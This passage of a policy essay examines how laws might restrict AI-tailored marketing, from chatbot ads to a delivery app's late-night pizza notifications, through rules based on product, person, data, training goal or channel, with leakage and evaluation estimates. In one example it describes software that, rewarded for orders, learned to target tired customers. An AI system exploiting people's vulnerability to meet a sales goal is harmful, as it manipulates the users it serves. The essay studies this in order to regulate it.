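The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. Its main tool is the Federal Trade Commission's power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A chatbot that doesn't tell a dieter about a payment is a good candidate for a deception case, since the payment would matter to the dieter's choice.

Unfairness has a stricter test. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The Commission accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial, which is more promising for the pizza case than the AI Act's focus on serious harm. But the company would argue that the nurse could have turned off notifications and that other customers like the discount.

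The agency has less power where children are concerned, because Congress's 1980 restriction on its rules is still in force. But it can enforce the federal children's privacy law, which requires a parent's consent before online services collect personal data from children under 13. In September 2025 the Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots used by children. It ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test and make money from these chatbots, without accusing them of wrongdoing.

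States have gone further, though mostly to prevent self-harm and confusion about whether a user is talking to a machine. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they aren't human. California's law, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties and requires chatbots to remind users known to be minors to take a break every three hours. It also lets people sue. An earlier draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep users engaged, but legislators removed this. The law excludes customer service bots, so it wouldn't cover a delivery app's assistant.

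Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots comes closest to a rule against tailored persuasion. These chatbots must label ads and disclose sponsors. Their operators also may not use what someone types to decide whether to show them an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it, except to promote the chatbot itself. Investigators can check compliance from the company's software and records, without deciding whether any message was manipulative. But the law protects only people who use mental health chatbots, not those who tell a general assistant the same things.

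### How far can governments restrict persuasion?

Advertising is a form of speech, so companies can challenge these rules in court. In *Irwin Toy v Quebec* (1989), a toy company challenged Quebec's ban on advertising to children under 13, which covered food as well as toys. Canada's Supreme Court agreed that the ban limited free expression but upheld it by three votes to two. The majority accepted that young children are especially open to manipulation by advertising, relying partly on a report that Federal Trade Commission staff had written for the failed American plan.

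The evidence was weaker for older children, but the majority allowed the legislature to draw a reasonable line where researchers disagreed. The two dissenting judges didn't think Quebec had shown that advertising harmed children.

This reasoning would help a Canadian government defend a ban on AI-written ads aimed at young children, even though nobody has yet tested tailored AI persuasion on them. A rule protecting adults would be harder to defend. In 1995 the same court struck down a near-total ban on tobacco advertising because the government hadn't shown that a narrower ban would fail.

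American courts are more skeptical of limits on commercial speech. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about an electric company's advertising, the government can freely ban commercial speech that is misleading or promotes something illegal. To restrict other commercial speech, it must show that the rule directly advances a substantial government interest and isn't more extensive than necessary.

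A requirement that chatbots disclose payments would probably survive, because courts give governments more room to require factual disclosures than to ban truthful speech. A ban on late-night notifications for pizza would face a harder test. The government would have to show that the ban meaningfully reduced harm, and the food research would provide only modest evidence. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts ban on outdoor tobacco ads within 1,000 feet of schools, partly because it blocked too much communication with adults.

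A ban on using personal data to tailor ads would be hard to defend under *Sorrell v IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had barred drug companies from using doctors' prescription records for marketing without the doctors' consent. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it singled out marketing while allowing others to use the same records. A privacy law that limited nearly every use of the data would have a better chance of surviving than one aimed only at persuasion. Most experiments have found only small gains from tailoring, which would also make it harder to argue that a ban was necessary.

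Opponents of such rules argue that adults are entitled to hear truthful offers, including ones that suit them, and that a government able to ban "manipulative" messages could use that power against its critics. This concern is strongest for political persuasion, which American law protects much more than advertising. It's a good reason to prefer rules about payment and data to a general ban on manipulation.

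Supporters reply that courts protect advertising mainly because it helps people make informed choices. A message that software sends because the recipient is too tired to think carefully does little to help them do that. Supporters can also argue that choosing when to send a message is conduct, not speech. However, a rule that applies only to unhealthy food depends on what the message promotes, and American courts are suspicious of such rules. A rule against all late-night marketing notifications would avoid some of that suspicion but restrict many harmless messages.

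Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's words count as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. If other courts agreed, governments would have more freedom to regulate companion chatbots. A company advertising through a chatbot would still have a strong claim to speech protection, because the sales pitch would be its own.

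## How could rules on AI persuasion avoid the gaps in food marketing rules?

Sellers get around food marketing rules by moving their persuasion to places the rules don't cover. They will get around rules on AI persuasion in the same way when they profit from a choice that harms the buyer and have another way to reach that buyer. This is true of a delivery app that sells late-night pizza and of a manufacturer that pays a chatbot to recommend a sugary bar. A health service that helps smokers quit has no reason to get around such rules.

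Companies can shift advertising away from restricted channels without acting in bad faith. After Nesta estimated that the UK rules would affect only about 1% of food and drink advertising spending, The Grocer asked what campaigners had expected companies to do, and called the shift in spending "perfectly sensible". For *A ‘major breakthrough’, yet potentially ‘entirely ineffective’?*, Harris, Boyland and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight experts in 2021 about the planned UK online ban. One said that advertising money, like water, finds a way to consumers whatever you put in front of it. AI probably makes this shift cheaper. A burger chain that leaves television for billboards needs a new campaign, but a language model can turn the same offer into an email, a notification or a chat reply in seconds.

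### Where the comparison breaks down

A message has no equivalent of a nutrient score, so a rule on AI persuasion has to depend on something else that officials can check.

Limits based on the share of children in an audience, such as the UK's 25% threshold, also don't work for AI chats. Each chat has one user, so the share is either 0% or 100%, and the company has to know the user's age to tell which.

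Outsiders can't record private chats the way researchers recorded Chilean television. Even advertisers can lose track of ordinary online ads. One of the experts described a campaign in which the advertising software counted three times as many ads as the publisher did.

Finally, overly broad rules do more harm with AI persuasion than with food marketing. If a food rule bans a harmless ad, a family misses a yogurt commercial, but a broad ban on tailoring could stop a chatbot from using a smoker's own reasons to help him quit.

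AI persuasion is easier to regulate than television advertising in one respect, because the company's software can record each message, when it was sent and what the customer did next. Regulators of television ads never had such records.

### Five things a rule could depend on

| A rule based on | Example | What an official would check |
|---|---|---|
| The product | No AI-tailored promotion of HFSS food, gambling or high-interest loans | The product, against a list or a nutrient score |
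| The person | No ads to under-18s in chatbots | What the chatbot shows to test accounts set up as children's |
| The data | No use of chats to choose or word an ad | Whether a test user's ads change with what the user has said |
| The goal | No training a chatbot to make conversations longer | Training records, and the results used to choose between versions |
| The channel | No paid recommendations in a chatbot's answers | Contracts and payments |

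### The product

Rules that restrict advertising for particular products are the easiest to apply to AI persuasion, because governments have already classified the products. The UK food rules probably cover a chatbot's paid recommendation of a listed snack. If they also covered companies' own apps and emails, they would apply to a pizza chain's late-night message to a customer.

Nesta proposes milder safeguards for these channels, such as age checks at sign-up, a limit on the number of messages, or an easier way to opt out. Easier opt-outs would probably achieve little. Among adults who never opt out of food marketing, 62% told Nesta they stay for the discounts, and only 18% mentioned the difficulty of leaving.

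Companies would likely get around limits on product advertising by promoting their brands. A chatbot that can't mention a burger could still play a burger chain's mascot and chat with a teenager about football every evening. In Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026), Ines Zelch of the University of Jena says that influencing someone over weeks or months without naming a product is subtler and harder to evaluate than product placement. Lawmakers could follow Abu Dhabi's approach and let a company's chatbot promote the brand only alongside a product that passes the nutrient test.

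Rules based on the product being sold would block little useful persuasion, since offers of salads and help quitting smoking would stay legal. One expert objected that there is no point in restricting the marketing of something that shops sell freely. But people could still order a pizza whenever they wanted, and the rule would only stop software from choosing when to suggest one. An objection that is harder to answer is that these rules can't cover political persuasion or companion chatbots, which have no product to classify.

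### The person

Several bills in the US Congress would protect particular groups, but none is law. The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), from Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would ban chatbot companies from advertising to anyone under 18, including through product placement in conversation. Senator Markey's *Youth AI Privacy Act* would impose a similar ban, according to his office's summary. The *Senior Chatbot Protection Act*, which Senators Kelly and Justice introduced in July 2026, would set transparency and protection requirements for chatbots.

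Companies can get around a rule like this by persuading the adults around a child. One expert said that after Chile restricted ads aimed at children, brands turned to mothers, with messages about love and what is best for their child. A chatbot could likewise suggest a sugary cereal to a parent planning breakfasts.

Children can also pretend to be adults. In 2020 Google decided to show HFSS ads in the UK and EU only to users who said they were over 18. According to the experts, the policy relied on birth dates that users typed in and worked only when they were logged in. The SAFE KIDS Act would make companies treat every user as a child until they verified that the user was an adult. But it exempts chatbots used only for customer service, so a pizza app's assistant might still advertise to a 15-year-old.

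The main objection to rules that protect only children is privacy, because a company has to estimate everyone's age to find the children. One expert thought it made no sense to gather so much data to protect people from data gathering. Straight Arrow's *The privacy paradox* reports that civil rights groups are divided over a Senate bill that would restrict chatbots for minors. The bill tries to limit the harm to privacy by forbidding companies to sell age data, reuse it, or keep it longer than they reasonably need to. The UK avoided this problem with online food ads. *Regulating the Digital Obesogenic Ecosystem* (Montgomery and Chester, 2024) reports that policymakers considered limits based on age and time of day, and concluded that only a ban covering everyone would work.

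Rules that protect particular groups of people also miss anyone who is only temporarily vulnerable. One expert pointed out that a stressed adult with a lot to think about may be as easy to influence as a teenager. A company can check a customer's age once, but it would have to keep checking whether she was tired. A ban on persuading tired people would therefore push companies to detect tiredness, the ability that worried Nesta.

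### The data

The U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Foushee, would ban chatbot companies from using a person's chats to decide whether to show an ad, what to advertise or how to present it. Utah has a similar law for mental health chatbots, but the bill would also cover general-purpose ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026), a survey of chatbot bills, lists others that would ban companies from selling chat logs or using people's messages for advertising.

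Outside testers could check compliance with this rule using a paired-user test, which compares the ads shown to accounts that mention a diet with those shown to accounts that don't. Under the bill, any difference larger than chance would explain would suggest a violation. Individual users could also sue for up to $10,000 per violation.

The bill leaves a gap much like the UK exemption for companies' own media. It counts something as an advertisement only if a brand gives the chatbot company money or something else of value to display it, so a supermarket's chatbot could use a shopper's worries to sell the supermarket's own cakes. Companies could also use data other than chats to target people. Even without reading "I've just finished a twelve-hour shift," software could detect that someone has opened the app at 10:45 p.m. for the third night running. The bill partly covers this, since it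 also limits the use of personality and behavior profiles.

This rule would block more useful advertising than it first appears. The bill defines a chat log as anything the user types or the chatbot writes, which seems to include the current question. If so, a person's question about running shoes could not be used to show them an ad for running shoes. OpenAI argues that ads help people discover products while they are comparing options. Supporters could reply that the chatbot can still recommend shoes, as long as nobody pays for the recommendation. Lawmakers could also allow ads based on the current question and ban the use of earlier chats, though even a single question, such as how to get a loan by Friday, can reveal a lot about a person.

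Tailoring has added little to persuasion in most experiments, so critics could also say that the rule targets the wrong thing. But most of those experiments gave the AI only a few facts about each person, not a history of their chats. And if tailoring does add little, advertisers lose little by giving it up.

### The goal

The pizza software learned to target tired people because the company rewarded it for orders. A rule about the goals companies train AI for would address that cause directly. Current proposals address it only in part, because they regulate what a chatbot does and leave companies free to choose those goals. The Youth AI Privacy Act would ban features that encourage minors to spend more time with a chatbot, such as push alerts, and would limit chatbots to recently collected data when personalizing replies to minors. The SAFE KIDS Act would forbid output designed to discourage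 a child from taking a break. The People-First Chatbot Act would require companies to assess their chatbots monthly for the risk of emotional dependence and compulsive use, using measures chosen by the Federal Trade Commission.

A company can escape a ban on one training goal by choosing a similar one. If it can't train a chatbot to lengthen conversations, it can train the chatbot to get more replies, which will usually lengthen them. Food companies do much the same when they cut a bar's sugar by just enough to pass the nutrient test.

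The UK government plans a healthy food standard that would set large food businesses mandatory targets for the healthiness of everything they sell, and let them choose how to meet them. Nesta favors this because a pass mark for each product gives companies a reason to improve only those close to passing, while a target for total sales rewards every improvement. A sales target also removes the incentive to move ads from one medium to another, since a cake sold through a billboard ad counts the same as one sold through a television ad.

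A similar target for AI could limit the share of sales that customers regret. In the invented test from earlier, tired customers regretted 75 of 90 pizza orders and 3 of 25 salad orders:

75 ÷ 90 = 83%

3 ÷ 25 = 12%

If the limit were 25%, the company couldn't keep sending tired customers the urgent pizza message, but it could send the salad one. Officials wouldn't need to decide whether either message was manipulative.

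A ban on certain goals could hurt good services. A language tutor may be right to maximize practice time, and a health service wants its chatbot to get as many people as possible to quit smoking. A target for regret would mostly not affect such services. But it depends on surveys, and people may say they regret a pizza because they think they should, or a company could survey only its happiest customers. The regulator could choose the sample itself and ask every company's customers the same questions. This would make comparisons between companies fairer, even if the answers were not quite honest.

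### The channel

A channel rule limits persuasion in a particular place or at a particular time, whatever the product. Senator Markey argued for treating chatbots as a separate channel in a January 2026 letter to OpenAI's Sam Altman. He contrasted ads beside search results, which people see while passively browsing, with ads inside an active, personalized conversation (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

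Representative Magaziner's *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require disclosure instead of a ban. Companies whose AI tools have more than 50,000 monthly users would have to disclose any payment that shapes an answer, including payments to leave out a rival and payments for the training data or hidden instructions behind the answer. Users could ask whether anyone had paid to influence what they had just read. But labels did little to protect readers in the e-book experiment, so disclosure would probably help investigators more than customers.

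Sellers can move to a channel the rule doesn't cover, as food companies did when they moved ads to bus stops. A snack maker could pay consultants to influence what chatbots recommend instead of paying a chatbot company. The bill's definition of a commercial arrangement may include that payment, but a chatbot company can't disclose a payment it doesn't know about.

In the EU, the limits on ads in a chatbot may depend on how the law classifies it. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as one of the largest search engines covered by the Digital Services Act, but the Act's ban on ads based on sensitive data applies to online platforms. The Next Web's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised* notes that the ban may therefore not cover ChatGPT, although people tell a chatbot things they would never type into a search box. The trade publication PPC Land, by contrast, lists the Act's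 ban on profiling minors among the rules that now apply. Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, has asked whether existing rules can prevent ads based on sensitive information from chats, according to MLex's *OpenAI ads' use of sensitive information questioned by EU lawmaker Gozi* (2026). The proposed Digital Fairness Act would resolve the question by extending the bans on sensitive-data ads and on profiling minors beyond platforms.

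A complete ban on chatbot ads would cut off revenue that OpenAI uses to help fund the free version of ChatGPT. Restricting the hours when companies can send marketing would lose less revenue. A ban on marketing notifications after 10 p.m. would protect the nurse without anyone having to know her age, her mood or what was on the pizza, although the company could still send the message at 9:55.

### Estimating how much a rule will leak

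Before passing a rule, lawmakers can estimate how much persuasion it would remove:

share removed = share covered × share that stays put

Persuasion stays put if sellers give it up instead of moving it. Nesta's estimates for the UK food rules (8.3% of spending covered, half of it moving to brand ads, 21% of the rest staying put) give

8.3% × 0.50 × 0.21 = 0.9%

which Nesta rounds to 1%. Wider coverage alone wouldn't help much. Nesta's broadest option would cover 33% of spending, but if companies moved their money as readily as before, it would remove only

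33% × 0.50 × 0.21 = 3.5%

In practice the result should be better, because this option would also close some of the places that the money moves to.

The same calculation works for AI. Suppose 25% of the sales messages that AI systems tailor to individuals are paid ads in chatbots, and 60% come from sellers' own apps, emails and assistants. (These figures and the ones in the table are invented.) A narrow rule covers only the paid ads, and a broad one covers both.

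| Rule | Covered | Stays put | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: paid chatbot ads | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| Broad: sellers' own apps and assistants too | 85% | 50% | 42.5% |

The broad rule covers 3.4 times as many messages as the narrower one and removes 8.5 times as many, because it also blocks the easiest way to avoid the narrower rule. It would also restrict many more harmless messages, so lawmakers should do this calculation separately for messages they want to stop and messages they want to keep.

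The formula treats a message that moves as if it had the same effect in its new place. A fuller version allows for a difference:

share removed = share covered × (1 − share that moves × relative strength)

Under the narrow rule, 80% of the messages move. If they are 70% as persuasive as before, the rule removes 11% of the persuasion:

25% × (1 − 0.80 × 0.70) = 11%

If the messages that move are 20% more persuasive, perhaps because the new channel is cheaper and people see them more often, the rule removes only 1%. Regulators therefore need to know both how many messages move and how persuasive they are in the new channel.

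### Archives, logs and access for researchers

The most advanced scheme for making AI ads visible comes from ChatGPT's new status in the EU. OpenAI must have a public archive of its ads by the end of December 2026, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Each entry must show the ad's content, who paid for it, when it ran, how the advertiser targeted it and how many people it reached, and must stay in the archive for a year after the ad last runs.

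Lawmakers designed this kind of archive for ads that many people see. If software rewrites an ad for each person, the archive could contain a million entries for ads that each reached one person, or one entry that doesn't show the million versions. A useful entry for an AI-written ad would also need the instructions given to the model and the result it was meant to achieve. The archive covers only ads on designated services, so it would not include a pizza chain's own notifications.

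Approved researchers can also request internal data from designated services to study risks such as harm to health or to minors. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function. It is unclear how far the rules cover ordinary chat, but the two argue that OpenAI must at least account for its advertising system when it assesses risks.

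Researchers may struggle to get access in practice even when the rules grant it. Germany's regulator had received eight applications from researchers by the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over failures in its advertising archive.

The American bills would let outsiders see less. The AI Advertising Disclosure Act would require a company to keep an up-to-date internal register of its paid arrangements. The SAFE KIDS Act would require an independent audit every year, using test accounts and no real children's messages. Researchers could study the combined results but would have to promise not to identify any company, so they could report that some chatbots advertise to children but not which ones.

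The People-First Chatbot Act would bar government bodies from demanding chat logs without a court warrant. This would protect users' privacy but make large inspections difficult. The bill would also let users download their own logs, so researchers could instead ask volunteers to share theirs, although volunteers may differ from other users.

### Building the evaluation into the rule

Researchers have struggled to measure the effects of food marketing rules partly because governments didn't plan for evaluation. Chile's law took effect everywhere on the same day, which left no region without the law for comparison, and nobody counted the ads on London's transport network before the ban there. A rule on AI persuasion could avoid both problems by requiring companies, from the start, to keep the records researchers need.

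Records need to begin before companies hear about the rule, not just before it takes effect. Large food companies began following the UK rules three months early, and some may have moved money to billboards years before that. Researchers also need at least a year of earlier data so they can compare each month with the same month before the rule.

A rule on notifications, unlike a television ban, can apply to some customers before others. The law could start with customers whose account number ends in an even digit and cover everyone else six months later. The two groups would differ only by chance, so researchers wouldn't need to find a similar city for comparison. Half the customers would go unprotected for six months, but governments often delay rules for everyone, as the UK did four times, and learn nothing from the wait. Companies might send extra messages to the unprotected half, so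 researchers should compare each group with its own earlier records.

The study has to be large enough. Bristol's estimate had a margin of about 6.8 percentage points on either side. Margins shrink with the square root of the sample, so to cut this one to 2 points would take

(6.8 ÷ 2)² ≈ 11.6

times as many households, or about 2,500 in Bristol and 9,200 in the comparison areas instead of 217 and 795. Even then, a larger sample wouldn't remove any hidden differences between Bristol and the other places.

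Company logs make large samples much easier to get. Suppose 20% of a delivery app's customers order after 10 p.m. in a typical week, and the government wants to know whether a ban on late notifications lowers this to 19%. The rule of thumb used earlier gives

16 × 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 0.01² = 25,600

customers in each group. A company with ten million customers could provide that easily. But if the rule started city by city instead of account by account, the study would need more people, because customers in the same city share the same weather and the same football matches.

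Logs from one app can't show whether the nurse ordered from a rival app or bought a frozen pizza on the way home. To find out, researchers would still need to track everything a sample of households buys, as they did in London and Bristol. They would also need test accounts or volunteers' records to check that the company's logs were complete.

The government should also decide in advance what counts as success. One expert in the study by Harris and colleagues thought campaigners had made a mistake by not linking each action to an indicator it could change. A marketing rule can't be expected to cut obesity among young children by 10% in five years, the expert said, but researchers can check whether the ads have gone and whether children still remember the brand. For a ban on late-night notifications, researchers could measure how many messages are sent after 10 p.m., how many orders are placed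 then, and what share of those orders customers regret the next morning.
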